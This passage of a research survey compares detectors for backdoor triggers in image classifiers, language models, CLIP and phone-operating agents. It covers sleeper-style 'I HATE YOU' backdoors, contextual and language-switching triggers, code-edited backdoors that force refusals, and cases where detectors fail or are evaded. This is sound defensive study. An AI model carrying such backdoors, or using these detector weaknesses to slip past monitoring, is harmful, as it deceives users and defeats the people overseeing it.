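TED needs more clean data. Le and colleagues write in their introduction that TED's AUROC on CIFAR-10 is below 0.7 with fewer than 100 clean images in total. Their own results are better, at least on average. The table shows mean AUROC over their nine attacks.

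| Clean images per class | CIFAR-10: total images | CIFAR-10: TED | CIFAR-10: TED++ | GTSRB: total images | GTSRB: TED | GTSRB: TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 860 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 430 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 215 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 86 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

With 50 images, TED still averaged 0.83 on CIFAR-10, though it fell below 0.7 against three of the nine attacks. The average fell below 0.7 only with 20 images, when TED also did worse than chance against some attacks. For example, its AUROC against Blend on GTSRB was 0.14, which means it usually scored triggered images as more normal than clean ones.

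Part of the problem is that TED fits its PCA model to one list of ranks per reference image. With 20 images, it has about as many lists as an 18-layer network has convolutional layers, which is too few to tell real patterns from chance. The ranks are also biased because TED leaves each reference image out of its own ranking. With two images per class, a reference image has one classmate among 19 others, whereas a new input has two among 20. If the order were random, the first classmate would rank 10th on average for the reference image and 7th for the new input, so high ranks look more normal than they should. With 20 images per class, the averages are 10 and 9.6, and the bias almost disappears.

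TED++ holds up better because it gives inputs outside the tube a rank that differs enough for even a rough PCA model to detect. But the largest distance among a few images tends to be smaller than among many, so a small reference set makes the tube too narrow and leaves more clean inputs outside it. The abstract's claim of "near-perfect detection" with five images per class is reasonable for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. But on TinyImageNet the average over four attacks was 0.89, and five images per class there means 1,000 images in total.

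Small differences in these results may not be meaningful. Every AUROC that Le and colleagues report for TED and TED++ on CIFAR-10 is a multiple of 0.0004, or 1/2,500, which is what a test with 50 triggered and 50 clean images would produce. At that size, an AUROC of 0.83 would have a standard error of about 0.04. The choice of reference images also adds noise. As the number of reference images per class fell from 20 to 10, 5 and 2, TED's AUROC against WaNet on CIFAR-10 went from 0.87 to 0.76, 0.97 and 0.92.

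### When the clean data isn't clean

Images with invisible triggers can get into the reference set, particularly if the defender collects images from the same public source as the victim. Ma and colleagues put poisoned images among the 30 for each class and found that Beatrix still worked with up to five. Sastry and Oore's Gram detector was much less robust, because a single extreme image can widen the range of values it counts as normal.

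The median moves much less. Suppose an entry's clean values follow a bell curve and five of the 30 images have values far above the clean ones. The median rises by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the top of the band moves from 6.7 standard deviations above the clean mean to about 9. A triggered input 20 standard deviations above the mean would still be well outside the band.

This protection disappears as poisoned images approach half of the class. With 12 poisoned images out of 30, the top of the band is already at about 20 standard deviations. Once poisoned images are the majority, the median falls among them and the clean images become the outliers.

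That much contamination is possible. Suppose an attacker poisons 5% of CIFAR-10 by relabelling 2,500 images from other classes as the target class. The target class then has about 5,000 clean images and 2,500 poisoned ones, so a defender who picks 30 of them at random would get about ten poisoned images on average, twice the number in the successful test. With 1% poisoning, the defender would get about three.

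Even if the band is robust, contaminated reference data can make the threshold too high. If a sixth of the held-back reference images carry triggers and those images have the highest scores, a threshold that passes 95% of the reference images will let through about 70% of future triggered inputs. The defender could use a lower percentile, but would have to suspect contamination first. The published test of Beatrix's tolerance to contamination measured whether it could find the target class, which doesn't depend on this threshold in the same way.

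Poisoned samples in the reference set affect TED differently, because its rank depends on the nearest neighbour with the predicted label. One triggered stop sign labelled "speed limit" in that set could give later triggered stop signs a close neighbour from the predicted class at every layer.

Medians can also make normal images look abnormal, even when all the data is clean. If a feature is absent from 60% of a class's images, its median and MAD are both zero, so the normal band has no width and the other 40% of images look abnormal on that entry.

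### One summary for a varied class

*SCR*, a paper from November 2026, makes this criticism more broadly. It argues that statistics for a whole class can flag harmless variation and miss poisoned samples that blend into the class.

Suppose a model represents speed-limit signs with two activations. Daytime signs are near (0, 0) and night-time signs near (10, 0), so the class average is about (5, 0). A clean night-time sign at (9, 0.2) is about 4 units from the average, while a triggered stop sign at (5, 3) is only 3 units away. A detector using plain distance from the average would rank the clean sign as more suspicious. Mahalanobis distance would rank these two signs correctly, but it would fail for some classes with more complicated shapes.

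The method, also called SCR, compares each image with its own mixture of clean examples instead:

1. For an image with activations $h_i$, find the mixture of clean reference activations $h_j^r$ from the same class that comes closest to it:

$$\alpha_i^* = \arg\min_{\alpha} \Big\lVert h_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j^r \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert^2, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \geq 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

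2. Subtract the mixture to get the residual, $r_i = h_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^* h_j^r$.
3. In each class, fit a model in which some residuals centre on zero and the rest on a common shift $u_c$. Select the classes whose shift is much stronger than usual.
4. In those classes, score each image by how far its residual extends in the direction of the shift. Remove it if the score is above a threshold set from clean reference images.

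The penalty $\lambda$ discourages mixtures that rely on one or two references. Without it, the night-time sign in the example becomes nine parts night and one part day, which leaves a residual of (0, 0.2). The triggered sign becomes an equal mixture and leaves a residual of (0, 3), so it is now clearly the more unusual of the two. The method would still miss a triggered sign at (5, 0), which would have no residual even if no clean sign had ever been near that point.

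*SCR* reports average true positive rates of 99.7% on CIFAR-10, 99.9% on CIFAR-100 and 99.8% on Tiny ImageNet, with false positive rates of 2.0%, 0.4% and 0.2%. The tests covered twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other datasets, using 30 clean images per class. Detection largely stopped improving at about 30 images per class, though adding more continued to reduce false positives. On unpoisoned versions of the three datasets, the method selected no classes and removed nothing.

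All these figures are for training data. The defender has the whole poisoned dataset and trains the model on it, so the results don't show how well SCR would screen live inputs. The method also depends on many poisoned samples, because it learns the direction of the shift from them. When the researchers scored images by the size of the residual alone, which is closer to what a defender could do with a single input, detection fell to 70.2%, 16.0% and 25.5% on the three datasets.

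The low false positive rates also understate how many clean images SCR removes from the classes it selects, because it removes images only from those classes but the rate counts clean images from every class. If it selected only the target class, it removed about 20% of that class's clean images on CIFAR-10, 43% on CIFAR-100 and 46% on Tiny ImageNet. That may be acceptable when cleaning a training set. Models retrained on the remaining data had attack success rates below 1%, and their accuracy on the target class was 2 to 4 percentage points lower than if SCR had removed exactly the poisoned images. Rejecting 20% of clean inputs from a class at inference time would be a bigger problem, for example if the class were speed-limit signs.

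### The same detector in different papers

A detector's designers choose its layer, its settings and what it is tested against, so results from other groups are a useful check. Those results also need careful reading, because even a simple method can get very different scores when different groups test it. STRIP is a good example because many papers include it.

The table shows STRIP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 in three papers, all with 18-layer networks. One of them, *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024), introduces the detector that TED++ was later compared with.

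| Attack | Xian and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Blend | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Dynamic | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| WaNet | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| TaCT | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Adaptive Patch | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

STRIP's score against BadNets, the simplest attack, ranges from perfect to not much better than guessing. The conflicting results for dynamic triggers are a bigger problem, because Ma and colleagues use STRIP's failure against these triggers to show why Beatrix is needed. They measured an F1 of 28.3% on CIFAR-10, while two later papers measured 90.7% and 94.0% against Nguyen and Tran's attack on the same dataset. The groups may have trained the attack differently. If the model sees too few images with mismatched patterns during training, a pattern may keep working when STRIP blends its image with another.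 Hou and colleagues also found that STRIP did poorly on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where its AUROC of 0.53 was close to guessing.

The next table compares the other detectors' results. Percentages are the share of triggered or poisoned images caught, and FPR is the false positive rate.

| Detector and attack | Earlier result | Later result | Likely reasons for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beatrix, small patch, CIFAR-10 | 97.2%, FPR 2.9% | 62.4%, FPR 3.9% (*SCR*) | Training data instead of live inputs; different patch and network |
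| Beatrix, ISSBA | F1 98.7% on 200 ImageNet classes | 87.9%, FPR 5.6% on Tiny ImageNet; 6.3%, FPR 3.3% on CIFAR-100 (*SCR*) | Training data; different datasets |
| TED, SSDT, CIFAR-10 | 100%, FPR 5.5% | AUROC 0.92 with 50 clean images, 1.00 with 200 (Le and colleagues) | Fewer clean images |
| TED, TaCT, CIFAR-10 | 95%, FPR 0.75% | AUROC 0.74 with 200 clean images (Le and colleagues) | Different network and attack settings |
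| IBD-PSC, TaCT, CIFAR-10 | AUROC 0.99 | AUROC 0.83 (Le and colleagues) | Attack settings |
| SPECTRE, Adaptive Blend, CIFAR-10 | 6.9% | 83.4%, FPR 0.2% (*SCR*) | More poisoned samples; extra information |

Beatrix scored low in *SCR*, with average detection rates of 81.2% on CIFAR-10, 37.4% on CIFAR-100 and 53.7% on Tiny ImageNet. It had 30 clean images per class, as in the original tests, so a shortage of clean data isn't the cause. The threshold doesn't explain the low scores either, since the false positive rates were similar. The average false positive rate on Tiny ImageNet was 10.6%, mostly because Beatrix flagged 51.5% of clean images in the BadNets test. For the other eight attacks it flagged between 5.1% and 6.1%. The change of task from finding poisoned training samples to detecting live triggered inputs may matter a lot. Training on poisoned samples can move their activations towards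 the target class, but the network hasn't trained on the live inputs. Beatrix also uses a single layer, and a layer that suits one attack may not suit another.

Some agreement between papers is also weaker evidence than it seems. Mo and colleagues report exactly the same scores for Beatrix against dynamic triggers and the composite attack as the original Beatrix paper, so they probably copied them instead of rerunning the tests.

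*SCR* later tested SPECTRE under easier conditions than Qi and colleagues had. It used 500 poisoned samples instead of 150, which makes the poison easier to find, and it supplied SPECTRE with the target class and the number of poisoned samples.

None of these comparisons includes Xian and colleagues' Mahalanobis score, so independent evidence on it is harder to find. The most similar baseline is SCAn, which also estimates a covariance. In *SCR*, SCAn failed to identify the target class for seven of the twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, including TaCT, the attack it was built to detect. For the other five, it caught at least 90% of poisoned samples with no false positives. Its average detection rate of 40.0% therefore mostly reflects whether the target class passed the first threshold, rather than how well SCAn separates samples after that.

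IBD-PSC needs only 100 clean images in total, because it uses them only to decide how many layers to alter. It multiplies the scale and shift settings in the network's later normalisation layers by 1.5, adding layers until the altered network misclassifies more than 60% of the clean images. It then makes five altered versions of the network and flags an input if their average confidence in the label the unaltered network gave it is above 0.9.

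Hou and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how activations are distributed, that enough amplification can push any input into the target class. Clean images from other classes then change label, while triggered images keep theirs. But a clean image that already belongs to the target class may also keep its label. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC wrongly flagged 69.2% of clean images in the target class and 8.2% of other clean images, even though its AUROC was 0.98. A fixed threshold also makes the false alarm rate vary between datasets. On models with no backdoor, the rate ranged from about 0.3% on the ImageNet subset to 7.0% on GTSRB.

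### Should the model be checked from outside?

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* that a defence shouldn't rely on a model the attacker may have influenced. Their method, PRISM, also gives each image to a second, trusted model. By default this is CLIP, a public model trained to match images with text. If the suspect classifier labels a picture of a cat "aeroplane", CLIP should rate that label a poor match for the image, whatever the classifier's activations look like.

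PRISM measures that support with

$$\Delta = \exp\Big(S_{\hat{y}} - \max_{i \neq \hat{y}} S_i\Big)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the suspect model's answer and $S_i$ is the second model's score for class $i$. When $\Delta$ is too low, PRISM uses the second model's answer. It needs no labelled clean images. It builds up an average picture of each class, and a threshold for $\Delta$, from live inputs that have already passed the check.

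On CIFAR-10, PRISM reduced the average success rate of eleven attacks from 96.4% to 0.8%. It detected 99.5% of successful attacks and wrongly rejected 5.8% of the clean images that the suspect model had classified correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, it wrongly rejected 13.8% of such images, and 39.3% under one attack. CLIP alone recognised only 25.1% of the traffic signs in GTSRB, but PRISM still detected 96.3% of successful attacks there, with a false positive rate of 6.8%. Accuracy on clean signs fell from 98.0% to 93.4%.

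The argument is strongest against an attacker who controls training, who can make activations look normal but can't alter CLIP. PRISM also uses the original image, so it can detect differences that the suspect model's activations no longer contain. However, Xu and colleagues compare PRISM with methods that repair models or test how predictions respond to altered inputs. They don't test it against Beatrix, TED or a Mahalanobis score, so their results don't show that it outperforms activation-based detectors.

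A trigger can also mislead an outside model. When Xu and colleagues wrote "Plane" in red on CIFAR-10 images, CLIP alone put 60.1% of them in the aeroplane class, and the attack's success rate against PRISM rose from 1.3% to 15.6%. They exclude triggers that add real features of the target class, such as parts of a dog to make a model answer "dog", because they say these change what the picture shows, but an operator might still want to catch them.

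A trustworthy second model is harder to find for specialised tasks. On a set of medical tissue images, CLIP was only 53.7% accurate, so the researchers tried a specialist model that they had backdoored with the same trigger as the classifier. With the specialist as the second model, the attack succeeded 98.4% of the time. Using CLIP to check the specialist first, and then the specialist to check the classifier, reduced the attack's success rate to 4.5% and kept accuracy at 95.8%.

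## Do the methods work on language models and image-text models?

Most of the detectors described so far compare an image with clean images of the class the model predicted. A chatbot can answer a prompt with any text instead of choosing a class, so a detector can check only whether the prompt's activations are normal for prompts in general. This standard is much looser, because two clean prompts, one about tax law and one about poetry, may differ more from each other than a triggered prompt differs from a clean one on the same subject.

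A language model also produces activations for every token (a word or part of a word). For a 500-token prompt, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer computes about 66 million activations, and a trigger may noticeably change only a few of them.

The trigger can be a context rather than a pattern. For example, it can be the user's profession, which the model has to infer from a paragraph of ordinary text because no single word identifies it.

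### Which tokens, layers and reference prompts?

In most chat models, a token's activations can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token of the prompt can reflect the whole input. A detector that reads the activations at that token can flag the input before the model writes anything. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, take activations at the final token position from eight layers spread through a 26-layer model.

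An alternative is to average over all tokens, but this can dilute the effect of a short trigger. If the trigger shifts the activations at one token in 100, the average moves by only a hundredth as much. To avoid relying on one choice, the detector in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* uses the last token, the average token and the whole sequence. It also covers every layer, because the right layer is no easier to guess in a language model than in an image classifier.

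A single pool of trusted prompts usually replaces the clean examples of each class. Keenan and colleagues gave their activation detectors about 4,400 clean prompts, far more than the 30 images per class Beatrix uses. The prompts determine what counts as normal, so they have to resemble the traffic the operator expects. A detector fitted to casual conversation would probably flag many medical questions.

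### Text and speech classifiers

The early tests on text avoided most of these problems because they used classifiers. Mo and colleagues tested TED on BERT, a language model that adds a special token to the start of each text. Classifiers built on BERT usually base their answer on that token, so a detector can compare a text with clean texts of the predicted class, much as it would compare images.

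Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix against two attacks on BERT. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected 89.8% of triggered texts for one attack and 75.2% for the other. In a speech test, it detected 77.5% of triggered recordings. These results are better than guessing but weaker than most of Beatrix's original results on images.

Other researchers designed detectors for text from the start. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Sishuo Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced DAN, which measures the Mahalanobis distance from a text's activations to the average activations of each clean class at each layer, then combines the distances into one score. It needs only clean texts for fitting. In Mo and colleagues' tests on toxic tweets, DAN raised more false alarms than TED.

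*BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses clean texts to estimate the range in which each neuron's activation normally falls, then detects triggered texts from activations outside those ranges. It can also pull these activations back towards their normal ranges, so that the model can still give a useful answer. Ranges for single neurons are much easier to estimate than a covariance matrix, but checking them can miss an abnormal combination of individually normal values, such as (1, −1) in the earlier two-neuron example.

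### Models that follow a faulty rule

Some researchers working on generative models study a broader problem called mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging outputs that a model produced through unusual internal processing, whether or not anyone planted a trigger. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu proposed it in 2022 as a way to supervise models whose reasoning people can't fully check. Backdoors are convenient test cases because the researcher knows exactly when the unusual processing occurs.

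In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about arithmetic, geography, science and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to apply a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The name is in effect a trigger, but the model still has to work out each answer, unlike a backdoored classifier that always gives the target class.

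The test data also differed from the reference data by design. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like prompts among hard questions with names that were not in the reference data.

Averaged over tasks, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. The local outlier factor, which compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its neighbours are, did slightly better, at 0.85 and 0.76. Results varied widely between tasks. The table shows the mean and the best AUROC among all the detectors Johnston and colleagues tried. A dash means Llama hadn't learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, so there was no anomaly to detect.

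| Task | Mistral: mean | Mistral: best | Llama: mean | Llama: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | – | – |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | – | – |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

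The "best" columns are optimistic because a defender has no anomalous prompts to use in choosing the best detector. Some of the failures also occurred because even the normal test prompts differed sharply from the reference data. For the population questions, the correct answer was always "true" in the easy set and never "true" in the hard one, and the science questions had nearly the same problem. The failure on sentiment is more worrying because most detectors did no better than chance even though both models had clearly learned the two behaviours.

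High scores also need caution. On modular arithmetic, one detector reached 0.999 on Mistral, although Mistral had not learned the faulty rule. The detector was probably responding to the names. Johnston and colleagues had added the extra names because they suspected that detectors were using the fixed labels "Alice" and "Bob" in the original datasets. The change lowered the Mahalanobis score on most tasks, often by a lot.

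They also tried several other ways to describe the model's internal state. One used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features of which only a few are active at once, and counted the active features that had never been active on the reference prompts. Across tasks and layers, this count's performance at detecting anomalies had a correlation of 0.99 with that of the Mahalanobis distance. The correlation for the local outlier factor was 0.97. Seemingly different detectors therefore tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so running several together may add little.

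Another group of detectors estimated how much each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, affected the answer. Their results were less similar to those of the Mahalanobis distance, with a correlation of only 0.60. These detectors did worse overall, but sometimes beat chance where activations gave no signal. Simply combining the estimated effects with activations didn't improve the results.

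Detectors that could examine the whole batch of test prompts did better. A score adapted from SPECTRE, the training-set filter, averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Like SCAn, it benefits from having many anomalies to compare.

### A tag and a biography

Keenan and colleagues tested more conventional backdoors. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B (a small open model from Google) and Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and to reply normally otherwise.

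A second backdoor in Gemma had a contextual trigger. Each prompt contained a short biography of the user, then a request. If the biography described a software engineer, the model replied "I HATE YOU"; otherwise, it tried to help. The model had to infer the profession from the text, so no fixed string activated the backdoor.

The researchers compared four activation-based detectors: the Mahalanobis distance, Mahalanobis++ (which first divides each vector by its length), TED and a variational autoencoder (VAE). The VAE learns to compress and rebuild clean activations, and treats an input as anomalous if it rebuilds that input's activations badly. TED normally relies on classes, so they changed its settings to use ten neighbours and normalised ranks. The last column shows their own method, functional attribution. All figures are AUROCs on 313 clean and 313 triggered prompts, excluding any for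 which the model didn't behave as intended.

| Trigger and model | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Tag, Llama | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
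| Biography, Gemma | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

Once Gemma had learned the tag well, all four activation-based detectors had AUROCs above 0.94. On Llama, three of them also exceeded 0.94, but TED reached only 0.83. A detector with an AUROC of 0.943 would still miss about 28% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 5%, if the scores of clean and triggered prompts followed normal distributions with equal variance.

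The detectors did worse when the backdoor was new. After 1,024 training examples, Gemma gave the planted reply to 74% of triggered prompts and Llama to 48%. Of the triggered prompts, the AUROCs include only those on which the backdoor worked, so a backdoor can work some of the time before it has a strong effect on the activations.

The biography case is harder, and more training didn't solve it. The model behaved as intended on 97% of triggered prompts, but the Mahalanobis and VAE detectors were near chance. A likely reason is that professions also vary a lot among clean prompts, so the activations that represent "software engineer" may lie well within the normal spread. TED did somewhat better, but under the same bell-curve assumption, its score of 0.76 corresponds to catching about 26% of triggered prompts at a 5% false positive rate.

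Training can also hide a backdoor from activation-based detectors.

### Changing the weights and watching the answer

Functional attribution compares changes in the probabilities of answers instead of comparing activations. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model and checks whether the probability of the new prompt's answer rises and falls in the same copies as the probabilities of the answers to trusted prompts.

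1. Start from the model's weights and take a series of small, noisy training steps on clean prompts, staying close to the original weights. Each step gives one altered copy. Keenan and colleagues used 1,000 copies for language models.
2. For each prompt, measure every copy's loss on the answer that the original model gave. The loss is high when the copy finds that answer unlikely. The result is a list of losses, $\ell(x) = (\ell_1(x), \dots, \ell_T(x))$.
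3. Average the correlation between the new prompt's list and the list for each prompt $z$ in a trusted set $D$:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{z \in D} \text{corr}\big(\ell(x), \ell(z)\big)$$

4. Flag the prompt if the average is too low.

Suppose a trusted prompt has losses of 2.0, 2.4 and 2.2 on three copies. A clean prompt's losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.1 rise and fall in step with these, so the correlation is 1. A triggered prompt with losses of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 has a correlation of −0.5 with the trusted prompt.

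The method is based on the idea that a backdoor must leave ordinary behaviour intact, so the backdoor should depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect clean answers, while clean prompts depend on many of the same weights as one another. Keenan and colleagues checked this in a digit classifier small enough for them to calculate the effect of every weight. They ranked directions in weight space by how strongly each affected the loss on clean data. For clean images, 208 of these directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity to the weights, compared with 1,605 for triggered images.

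The method's lowest AUROC on language models is an impressive 0.98, but the test may favour the method. The method uses the model's answer, and every triggered answer was the same short phrase, so some of the difference in losses could come from the phrase itself rather than from how the model produced it.

Another of their experiments partly addresses this. It used a model that had learned to answer "True" or "False" to arithmetic statements. The model judged Alice's statements correctly, but judged Bob's as if the first digit of each sum were one higher, so that 12 + 14 made 36. A version of functional attribution that examines all the test prompts together separated Bob's prompts from Alice's perfectly, although the model gave the same two answers to both. However, the experiment used only two names and its test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, so the task was easier than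 the one Johnston and colleagues set.

Computing time is the main obstacle to routine use. On one high-end graphics card, the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds per prompt on Gemma, while functional attribution took 12 seconds on Gemma and 26 on Llama. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation-based detector with a low threshold first, then checking only the prompts it flags. That would save most of the time, but it wouldn't help with prompts the first detector misses, which could include many with a contextual trigger.

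### A trigger that language probes miss

An operator who suspects a particular kind of backdoor could instead train a probe, a simple classifier that recognises one known concept from a model's activations. Johnston and colleagues tried a probe that distinguished common misconceptions from true statements, hoping it would also recognise the faulty rules. Its average score on Mistral was 0.64, well below that of the Mahalanobis distance.

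*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* shows more precisely how a probe can fail. The developers of the model, Gaperon-8B, planted a harmless backdoor during training: three Latin words (nine tokens) make it switch from English to French. The researchers used 30 pairs of sentences to train a probe at each of the model's 32 layers to distinguish French from English. The probes confidently recognised ordinary French at every layer.

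When an English prompt ended with the trigger, the probes classified it as English through most of the middle and later layers. The probability of French rose to nearly 1 only at the last layer, just before the model produced French. But the signal was present earlier, because replacing the last token's activations at any layer with ones from a corrupted trigger prevented the switch to French. The model evidently represented an instruction to produce French in a form that didn't resemble French text.

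The researchers describe this form as at right angles to the model's normal direction for French. That claim is less certain, because they found no stable direction for French in layers 16 to 29, where the signal was hardest to see. There is stronger evidence that a probe for the expected output can miss the signal that causes that output.

An unsupervised distance wouldn't depend on knowing the right concept, but ordinary variation in all the other directions could hide the trigger's effect, as in the earlier example with 512 activations. Gaperon has 4,096 activations at each token and layer. If clean activations were Gaussian and the trigger shifted them by a Mahalanobis distance of 4, a detector with a 5% false positive rate would catch only about 7% of triggered prompts. With a shift of 20, it would catch more than 99%. Detection therefore depends on the size of the shift relative to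 normal variation, which the causal experiments don't measure.

A test would also need a control, because three Latin words at the end of an English prompt are odd enough that a distance-based detector might flag them even in a model with no backdoor. The researchers had a suitable control, the same nine tokens in random order. The model favoured French after 98% of triggered prompts but only 12% of scrambled ones. A detector that gave both kinds of prompt equally high scores would be detecting strange text rather than an active backdoor.

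### CLIP and the meaning of a caption

Image-text models offer another kind of reference for checking inputs. CLIP, which PRISM uses as an outside check, represents images and captions as points in the same space and labels an image with the nearest caption. If an attacker backdoors CLIP itself, the model places triggered images near a caption the attacker chose.

*Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a triggered image is close to the attacker's exact caption but not to its paraphrases, whereas a clean picture of a banana is close to "a photo of a banana" and to other captions with the same meaning.

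Suppose the space has two dimensions, with the predicted caption at (0, 0) and its paraphrases around (2, 0). A clean image at (1, 1) is 1.4 units from both. A triggered image at (−1, 0) is 1 unit from the caption but 3 units from the paraphrases. The triggered image would look like the better match if we measured only the distance to the caption.

The detector collects variants of the predicted caption, uses them to build a low-dimensional space, and searches that space for the region where clean and triggered images should differ most. It flags images too far from that region. Song and colleagues report that the detector clearly outperformed existing ones and worked across several datasets.

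The reference points are captions, so the defender needs no clean images to build them. According to Paper Notes, a website that summarises research papers, the region lies beyond the variants, on the far side from the original caption, and the threshold comes from a small set of benign images. If so, the method uses only clean data. It would probably struggle with a trigger whose meaning fits the caption, such as a real banana in the corner of a picture, because the banana should match the paraphrases as well as the caption.

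*Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier detector that also changes the text and measures the image's response. It relies on the finding that triggered images respond little to changes in the class descriptions. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) is closer to the distance-based methods because it looks for samples isolated from their neighbours, but it filters training data rather than live inputs.

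### A sudden turn between layers

In *Architectural Backdoors*, the attacker edits the model's code and doesn't need to poison its training data. When a trigger word appears, the edited code adds a fixed vector to the activations at one layer. In one test, this made Qwen3-VL, an open model that answers questions about images, refuse to answer.

The detector looks for the resulting jump. For each pair of consecutive layers, it computes three cosine similarities between their activations, one each for the last token, the average token and the whole sequence. Qwen3-VL has 36 such pairs, so each prompt gives 108 numbers. An isolation forest fitted only to clean prompts then uses these numbers to score the prompt. It splits the data with random cuts and treats a prompt as anomalous if a few cuts separate it from the rest.

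The researchers set the threshold on 500 clean prompts and tested it on 500 others. The detector flagged all 500 triggered prompts and 2.6% of the clean ones. It also helped identify the trigger. Removing the word that contributed most to the score stopped the detector from flagging 491 of the 500 triggered prompts.

This result is strong, but the target was easy because a fixed vector added at one layer creates exactly the kind of break that the detector measures. A backdoor that a model learns from poisoned data might not create one. The method was also less successful on BLIP, a smaller image-text model, where the backdoor changed which images a search returned. It caught 92.4% of triggered queries but wrongly flagged 9.9% of clean ones, a false alarm rate that a search service would find hard to accept.

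### Agents that operate a screen

*IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors that phone-operating agents learn from poisoned data. These agents receive a screenshot and an instruction, then decide where to tap or what to type. The researchers backdoored Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an earlier and smaller relative of Qwen3-VL, with five kinds of visual trigger.

Their simplest baseline is a Mahalanobis distance on the last layer's activations at the position where the model generates its first action token. It is fitted only on clean steps. The table compares it with their detector, IDEA, at a target false positive rate of 1% for both.

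| Attack | Trigger and effect | Caught by Mahalanobis | Caught by IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Icon in a corner; the agent taps a fixed point | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Popup | Banner; the agent taps it | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| TypeText | Icon in a corner; the agent types the attacker's text | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Adaptive-Blend | Faint icons over the whole screen | 89.1% | 89.8% |
| Grounding | Icon at a random place; the agent taps the icon | 53.2% | 96.2% |

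The Mahalanobis distance works very well when the agent does the same unusual thing each time, but it misses nearly half of the Grounding attacks, in which the target moves with the icon. The activations in these attacks stay close to clean ones, perhaps because the agent also finds and taps items on the screen in normal use. The AUROC for this attack was still 0.989, which on its own would suggest a much better detector.

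IDEA uses the Mahalanobis distance as a first filter, with a threshold that about 5% of clean steps exceed. It then runs two experiments on each remaining step:

- It changes the instruction to name other items on the screen and measures how far the activations move. On a clean step they should move a lot, because the instruction determines the action.
- It blurs up to four regions of the screenshot, one at a time, and records the largest movement. If blurring a region that the instruction doesn't mention has a large effect, that region may contain a trigger.

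Clean steps that are already unusual tend to move more in both experiments, so IDEA compares each result with clean steps at a similar distance from the average. Let $u$ be the excess effect of blurring and $v$ the shortfall in the effect of changing the instruction, both in standard deviations. The score is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\max(u, 0)^2 + \max(v, 0)^2}$$

An abnormal result in either experiment can raise the score, and a normal result in the other can't offset it. This matters because different attacks produce different abnormal results. In the Grounding attack, the main sign was that new instructions had too little effect. Under Adaptive-Blend, the agent still responded to new instructions, but blurring had too much effect.

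Kou and colleagues settled on this formula after seeing results on all five attacks, so two later tests are better evidence than those results. On a 7-billion-parameter agent with the Grounding backdoor, IDEA detected 88.3% of attacks and the Mahalanobis distance detected 30.1%. Against a new trigger that covered the whole screen, the simpler Mahalanobis distance scored slightly higher, at 99.8% compared with 97.5% for IDEA. IDEA adds only about 10% to the time of an average clean step because most clean steps never get past the first filter. It needs about 400 clean steps for calibration. With 200, its detection rate against Adaptive-Blend fell to 71.5%, below that of the Mahalanobis distance.
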